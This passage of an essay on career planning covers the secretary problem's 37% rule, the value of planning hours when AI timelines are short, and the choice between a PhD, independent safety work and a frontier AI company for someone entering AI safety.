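Once someone has decided, Lewis recommends that they finish the trial before evaluating it, instead of agonising throughout. He doesn't think arguments like his will stop everyone from over-deliberating, since many people who do it find it miserable and already half know it isn't working.

### The 37% rule

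Trying out jobs raises the same question on a larger scale. Mathematicians have an exact answer for a simplified version called the secretary problem. An employer sees a known number of candidates in random order, has to accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants the best one. Freiberger's *Strategic dating* explains the solution using romantic partners. You date the first 37% without settling, then choose the next one who is better than everyone so far.

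The 37% comes from a formula for the chance of ending up with the best candidate. If there are many candidates and the employer automatically rejects the first fraction x, that chance is −x ln x. It is highest when x is 1/e, or about 0.37, and the chance of success is then also about 37%. The rule fails badly when the best candidate was among those rejected at the start, which has a 37% chance of happening, because the employer is then left with whoever comes last.

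Applied to a 40-year career, the rule would mean exploring for 15 years. 80,000 Hours thinks this is too long, because several of the rule's assumptions don't fit careers. In the puzzle, exploring has no downside and the second-best option counts as no better than the worst. Both assumptions make the recommended exploration time too long. People also know something about jobs before trying them, which probably reduces the need to explore. But they can often go back to an earlier option, which makes exploring safer. On balance, 80,000 Hours suggests making exploration a top priority for 5–20% of a career, or two to eight years. For more detail, it refers readers to *How long should you take deciding your career?*, an essay on the blog Applied Divinity Studies.

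That range is a judgement, and the mathematics can support others. The pseudonymous website guccigrandfather, which has simulations of the problem, reports that if you care about how good your choice is, and not only about getting the very best, the share of options to explore before choosing falls to about one divided by the square root of the number of options. With 100 options, that is 10%, but someone who changes jobs every three years will have only about 13 in a career, so their share is closer to a quarter. The share rises if you might be able to return to an option you passed over, reaching around 60% in one of the site's simulations. *The Secretary Problem and Academic Careers* also argues for searching longer, because options you pass over may remain available as fallbacks.

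Two to eight years is 4,000 to 16,000 hours, at least five times the 800-hour maximum. But most of that time would go to testing careers, so none of this supports spending years on desk research.

### People who plan too little

The best reply to the criticism is that most people think too little about their careers. Lewis thinks that people in general decide too quickly, stumbling into choices that shape the rest of their lives, and that effective altruists think too long. 80,000 Hours sees both mistakes in its advising. Many of the people it talks to have barely considered which problems or careers to aim for.

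The organisation also thinks that having no long-term plan is usually a mistake for people who want to do a lot of good. The most valuable jobs tend to need specialised knowledge and contacts, which people are unlikely to pick up by chance. In some fields, people near the top have most of the impact, and getting there takes years of work in one direction. An academic's chance of a permanent post, for example, depends heavily on what they have published by the end of their postdoc.

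People's preferences change over a career, and so does the world. Most of the high-impact people 80,000 Hours knows wouldn't have predicted their current work ten years earlier. The organisation therefore recommends keeping the long-term plan loose and putting most of the planning effort into the next job. It thinks people under about 28 can reasonably do less long-term planning because their situation is changing so fast.

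This seems right to me as a compromise, but general advice will still push some readers the wrong way.

80,000 Hours has said that its early articles may have overemphasised the message not to worry about long-term plans, leaving some people with only a vague aim to "build career capital, any career capital". The 800-hour argument encourages more planning, but its most likely readers are probably people who already enjoy planning. A weekend of career planning could greatly help someone who has never compared their job with an alternative, but a person with 30 pages of notes and no applications should probably start applying.

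## Applying the advice to AI safety careers

People in AI safety try to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Many of them doubt that they have 40 years left in which their work could change the outcome, so for them the case for spending substantial time on career planning can't be based on having 80,000 hours to work.

### From 80,000 hours to 20,000

By 2015, the founders of 80,000 Hours had started to wonder whether the most important issues of the time might involve AI, according to the organisation's 2026 introduction. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while keeping its existing articles up. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and the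 organisation thought companies could plausibly build it by 2030.

The 2026 introduction also repeats a joke that 80,000 Hours should rename itself "20,000 hours", because the next ten years could matter so much. Ten years of full-time work comes to 20,000 hours. If, within that time, AI determines most of what a career could influence, the remaining 60,000 hours add little, so less time is worth spending on planning. Under the 1% assumption, planning would break even at about 198 hours instead of 792.

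### Planning with fewer hours left

The best stopping point falls much less than the ceiling. With fewer useful hours left, the earlier invented example, in which planning could add up to 5%, gives these results:

| Useful hours left | Best planning time | Net gain (hours) | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 182 | 3,770 | 3,810 |
| 20,000 | 127 | 830 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 350 | 480 |

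The value of another hour of planning is the improvement it brings multiplied by the useful career hours left. In this example, that improvement halves with about every 28 hours of planning, so if the useful hours left are halved, the best point to stop planning comes only about 28 hours earlier. Cutting them from 80,000 to 20,000 halves them twice, which moves that point about 55 hours earlier, and cutting them to 10,000 moves it about 28 hours more.

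So people can decide how long to plan without first settling their AI timeline, meaning their forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. Someone with 10,000 useful hours who spends 182 of them planning, as if they had a whole career ahead, loses only about 50 hours' worth of value compared with spending 99.

The big omission is the time lost to delay. At five hours a week, 99 hours of planning takes 20 weeks. If the planner spends those weeks in a job that does nothing about AI risk, the delay loses 800 working hours, more than the 500 that a 5% improvement on 10,000 hours would add. Planning full-time would take two and a half weeks. With a short horizon, how many weeks the planning takes matters more than how many hours go into it, and it makes sense to send applications while still planning.

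A person who misses an annual programme's deadline by a week may also have to wait a year, which is a fifth of a five-year horizon. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list of funded ways into the field, warns that most programmes run once or twice a year and open for applications only briefly. By October 2026, many of the coming winter's programmes had already closed to applicants. For people who are waiting, the site recommends filling in expression-of-interest forms, which nearly every programme accepts.

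### A PhD or a move within months

Alex Lawsen argued for preparing slowly in the 80,000 Hours interview discussed earlier, *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make* (2023). He pointed out that thinking "I only have a few years" means assuming both that AI will arrive in a few years and that any work after that will be useless. People who say they have ten-year timelines usually mean there is an even chance of AGI within ten years. Much of the remaining probability may lie decades away.

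The year AGI is most likely to arrive also may not be the year in which a person can help most. Lawsen thought that most useful work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, would happen shortly before AGI. He said that if AGI were ten years away, it could make sense to spend seven or eight of those years preparing, even on a PhD that contributed nothing directly. A newcomer who can't help for five years loses little by ignoring scenarios in which AGI arrives in three years.

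Todd sounded more urgent when Qureshi (2026) interviewed him for the organisation's podcast in May. He said people without a background in AI could get into operations, communications and policy roles in "just a couple of months". But he set out three timelines, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and didn't think everyone should bet on the shortest. A senior government official can do a lot immediately, while a new graduate may do more good later.

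Todd and Lawsen mostly had different jobs in mind, since Lawsen's example was a research scientist at a major AI company. The forecasts had also changed. Todd cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. Forecasters with good track records told Todd there was a 10% chance that this automation would begin in 2026. Todd thought the resulting feedback could compress five years of progress into one. In September, Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that agents smarter than any living person may exist within a couple of years.

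These forecasts come from people close to the technology, who see more than outsiders do, but many of them took their jobs because they already expected fast progress. Automating AI research also wouldn't immediately make all human work on safety useless.

Even if it did, the case against a PhD would depend more on when AI arrives in the other 40% of cases than on the 60%. The table below compares starting work now with first doing a five-year PhD. It assumes that useful work ends when AI arrives, that every year before then matters equally, and that the PhD contributes nothing. The first row uses an illustration from Lawsen, and the other two add different guesses to Clark's figure.

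| When AI arrives | Expected useful years if you start now | After a PhD | How many times more effective the PhD must make you |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% within 10 years, 50% in the next 20 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| 60% by the end of 2028, 40% in the next 20 years | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 60% by the end of 2028, 40% in the next 5 years | 2.4 | 0.16 | 15 |

The first two rows are close because most of the expected useful years come from the scenarios in which AI arrives late. A PhD is still reasonable for someone who gives those scenarios a decent chance, but not for someone who is nearly sure that AI will arrive by the early 2030s, unless they would do useful research as a student.

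80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, parts of which date from 2023, argues that a PhD isn't purely a delay, because students can do useful work during it and can drop out if timelines shorten. It concludes that a person's fit for a particular PhD matters more than when AI arrives. This holds in the first two rows, where a good fit could easily make up the difference, but it is hard to believe in the third.

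Lawsen said that someone who already has an offer to do the work they want to do in the long run should take it rather than keep preparing, because doing the work is also good training. He worried instead about people taking a job that is clearly a bad fit because it might let them help slightly sooner, such as a promising researcher organising events they dislike.

### The three-month crash course

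An 80,000 Hours adviser has written a crash course for people who want to enter AI safety quickly, and thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can switch within three months. The course begins with a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, which takes about seven weeks at 30 minutes a day. The aim is to be able to talk to someone at an AI safety conference for half an hour and leave them thinking you understand the main problems.

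The next step is to run small tests that fit into a weekend or a few evenings. A person might write a blog post about a think tank report, start a technical course or build a data dashboard. Meanwhile, they talk to people in the field, since a half-hour conversation can teach them more than a month of studying alone.

The adviser recommends applying early, even for people who are unsure how competitive they are. The adviser suggests sending about a quarter of applications to dream jobs, half to the person's main target, and the rest to safer jobs outside AI safety that build particular skills. The guide also recommends publishing work, because employers can't otherwise see what an applicant can do. 80,000 Hours heard this consistently in a survey of almost 40 AI safety organisations.

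The adviser gives no total, but someone who followed the plan for 13 weeks at ten hours a week would spend 130 hours on it. Reading would take about 24 hours and ten half-hour conversations another five. That makes about 29 hours of desk research, almost exactly what the first four rungs of 80,000 Hours' general ladder require. The other 100 hours or so would go to projects and applications, which are career tests.

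The evidence that the plan works is weak. The adviser says almost everyone they advised who found work in AI safety followed these steps, but doesn't say how many people followed them without finding work. According to the guide, people without relevant experience may also need to spend a year in another job first. Still, the plan starts with quick steps, so someone who hates the work will probably find out within a few weekends.

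### A software engineer's choice

Consider an invented software engineer with six years' experience at an ordinary technology firm and no background in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. She has three options:

- a safety role at a frontier AI company, one of the firms building the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind
- a job at an independent safety organisation such as METR, which evaluates how safe those companies' systems are
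- a PhD in machine learning.

An evening or two of reading can settle some of this. According to 80,000 Hours, a strong software engineer can apply to help run safety experiments right away, even without machine learning experience. Most people who lead research have PhDs, which take four to six years. Admission to a top-20 programme would probably require a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. The engineer has neither, so she might need a year or two as a research assistant first. She can drop the PhD if she mainly wants to build things, but if she wants to lead research, she should keep it as an option and count on five to eight years in total.

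She can't find out by reading whether anyone would hire her or whether she would enjoy the work. DeepMind's safety team once said, as a rough test, that it would probably interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could fix a very serious bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work.

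Both tests are probably out of date. Todd told Qureshi that AI had become very good at software tasks that take several hours, so completing such a project is now weaker evidence of a person's ability. A few hundred hours is also more than the best planning time in any row of the first table above. She would do better to spend a weekend reproducing one result and then apply for several jobs to see what employers test for today.

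In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Lawsen said that five first-round rejections mean little, though they are a reason to have someone check your CV for mistakes. He said that twenty applications that got almost nowhere could be a good reason to stop pursuing that kind of role for now, but stressed that the number depends on the field. He also thought that someone who always gets past the first round isn't applying ambitiously enough.

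If both employers make her an offer, she can ask each how hard the job would be to fill if she declined. One might have three other candidates who are nearly as good, while the other has searched for nine months and found nobody else. Lawsen thought this was a reasonable question when two jobs seem about equally valuable and suit the person equally well.

None of this would tell her whether working at a frontier company does more good than harm.

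### Whether to work at a frontier company

80,000 Hours' review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), informed by three surveys of people with relevant expertise, answers "it's complicated" but describes some safety, governance and security roles at these companies as probably among the highest-impact jobs available. Staff can study stronger models with more computing power and work alongside the people who decide how to release them. A company that takes risks seriously may also influence its rivals. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 tying its AI development to safety measures, OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar ones.

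The main objection is that these companies are racing to build the systems that safety researchers fear. The review says that most jobs there, including sales and operations, mainly speed up that race, and it advises readers to avoid them unless they have great trust in the company. Even safety work can speed up the race. Training models on human feedback made them easier to control but also more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field. The review rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway, because an employer who makes you an offer probably expects you to do the job better than the next candidate, and doing harmful work better makes things worse.

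80,000 Hours has become more worried over time. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explains that it updated the review because of events in the preceding year. Several senior safety staff, for example, had left OpenAI, complaining of a lack of support.

The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. A month later, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, urged others to leave too. In his open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says that people who leave can help build safer alternatives. He runs a nonprofit doing this, LawZero, to which Canada and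 Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He is therefore also recruiting, though he is unlikely to have founded LawZero without believing the argument.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is harsher. It argues that one more researcher probably wouldn't improve a company's odds much, and that a contract might stop the researcher from taking an important safety discovery elsewhere.

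Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Employees can also apply pressure from inside. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells frontier staff they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". It reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments, but two of its three examples are people who left and did influential work elsewhere.

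People who believe the danger is real still disagree about whether to work at an AI company. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Joe Benton shared Coxon's fears and left Anthropic's safety team for METR. Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on AI risk at a large funder, had joined Anthropic the year before. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says that his new job was to help design the character of the company's model, Claude. The disagreement is largely about what one more safety-minded employee changes, which nobody can measure.

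### Thinking longer when a job might do harm

The basic argument for career planning is that a bad choice wastes time. Thinking before accepting a job is even more valuable when the job could make a catastrophe more likely, which would be worse than wasting time.

In a simple example with invented numbers, the engineer's independent job would certainly do 1 unit of good. The company job would do 2 units if it helps, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will. If it would otherwise achieve nothing, its expected value is 1.2, so she should take it. If she could first find out whether it would help, she would take the company job if so and the independent job if not, for an expected value of 1.6. The information value is the difference, 0.4.

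If the company job does 2 units of harm in the worst case, its expected value falls to 0.4, and the independent job becomes the better choice unless she is more than 75% confident that the company job would help. Finding out whether it would help is now worth 0.6 if she would otherwise take the independent job. If she would otherwise accept the company's offer without much thought, it is worth 1.2, three times as much as before. Extra deliberation therefore matters most for people who would drift into the riskier job, which is easy to do when salaries are high and hiring is fast.

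If a unit is two years of useful work, or 4,000 hours, an information value of 0.6 equals 2,400 hours. Spending a 40-hour week on inquiries would then be worthwhile even with only a 5% chance of settling the question, because the expected gain would be 120 hours (5% of 2,400).

The engineer should spend those hours on questions she can answer. People who know far more than she does have argued about the general dispute for years, and another month of reading probably wouldn't change her view. But she could learn from a few conversations with current and former staff what the team actually does, whether it has ever delayed a release, and what she could say publicly after leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies steering people who applied for safety roles towards other jobs,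 so she should check that the offer is for the work she applied to do.

If she still can't tell whether the company job would help, the independent job is the safer choice, provided she would be about equally good at it. If the company job looks clearly better, she could take it with enough savings to leave, keep friends outside the company, and write down beforehand what would make her quit. Her judgement may get worse once she is inside. Bengio admits he spent a long time believing "what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved.
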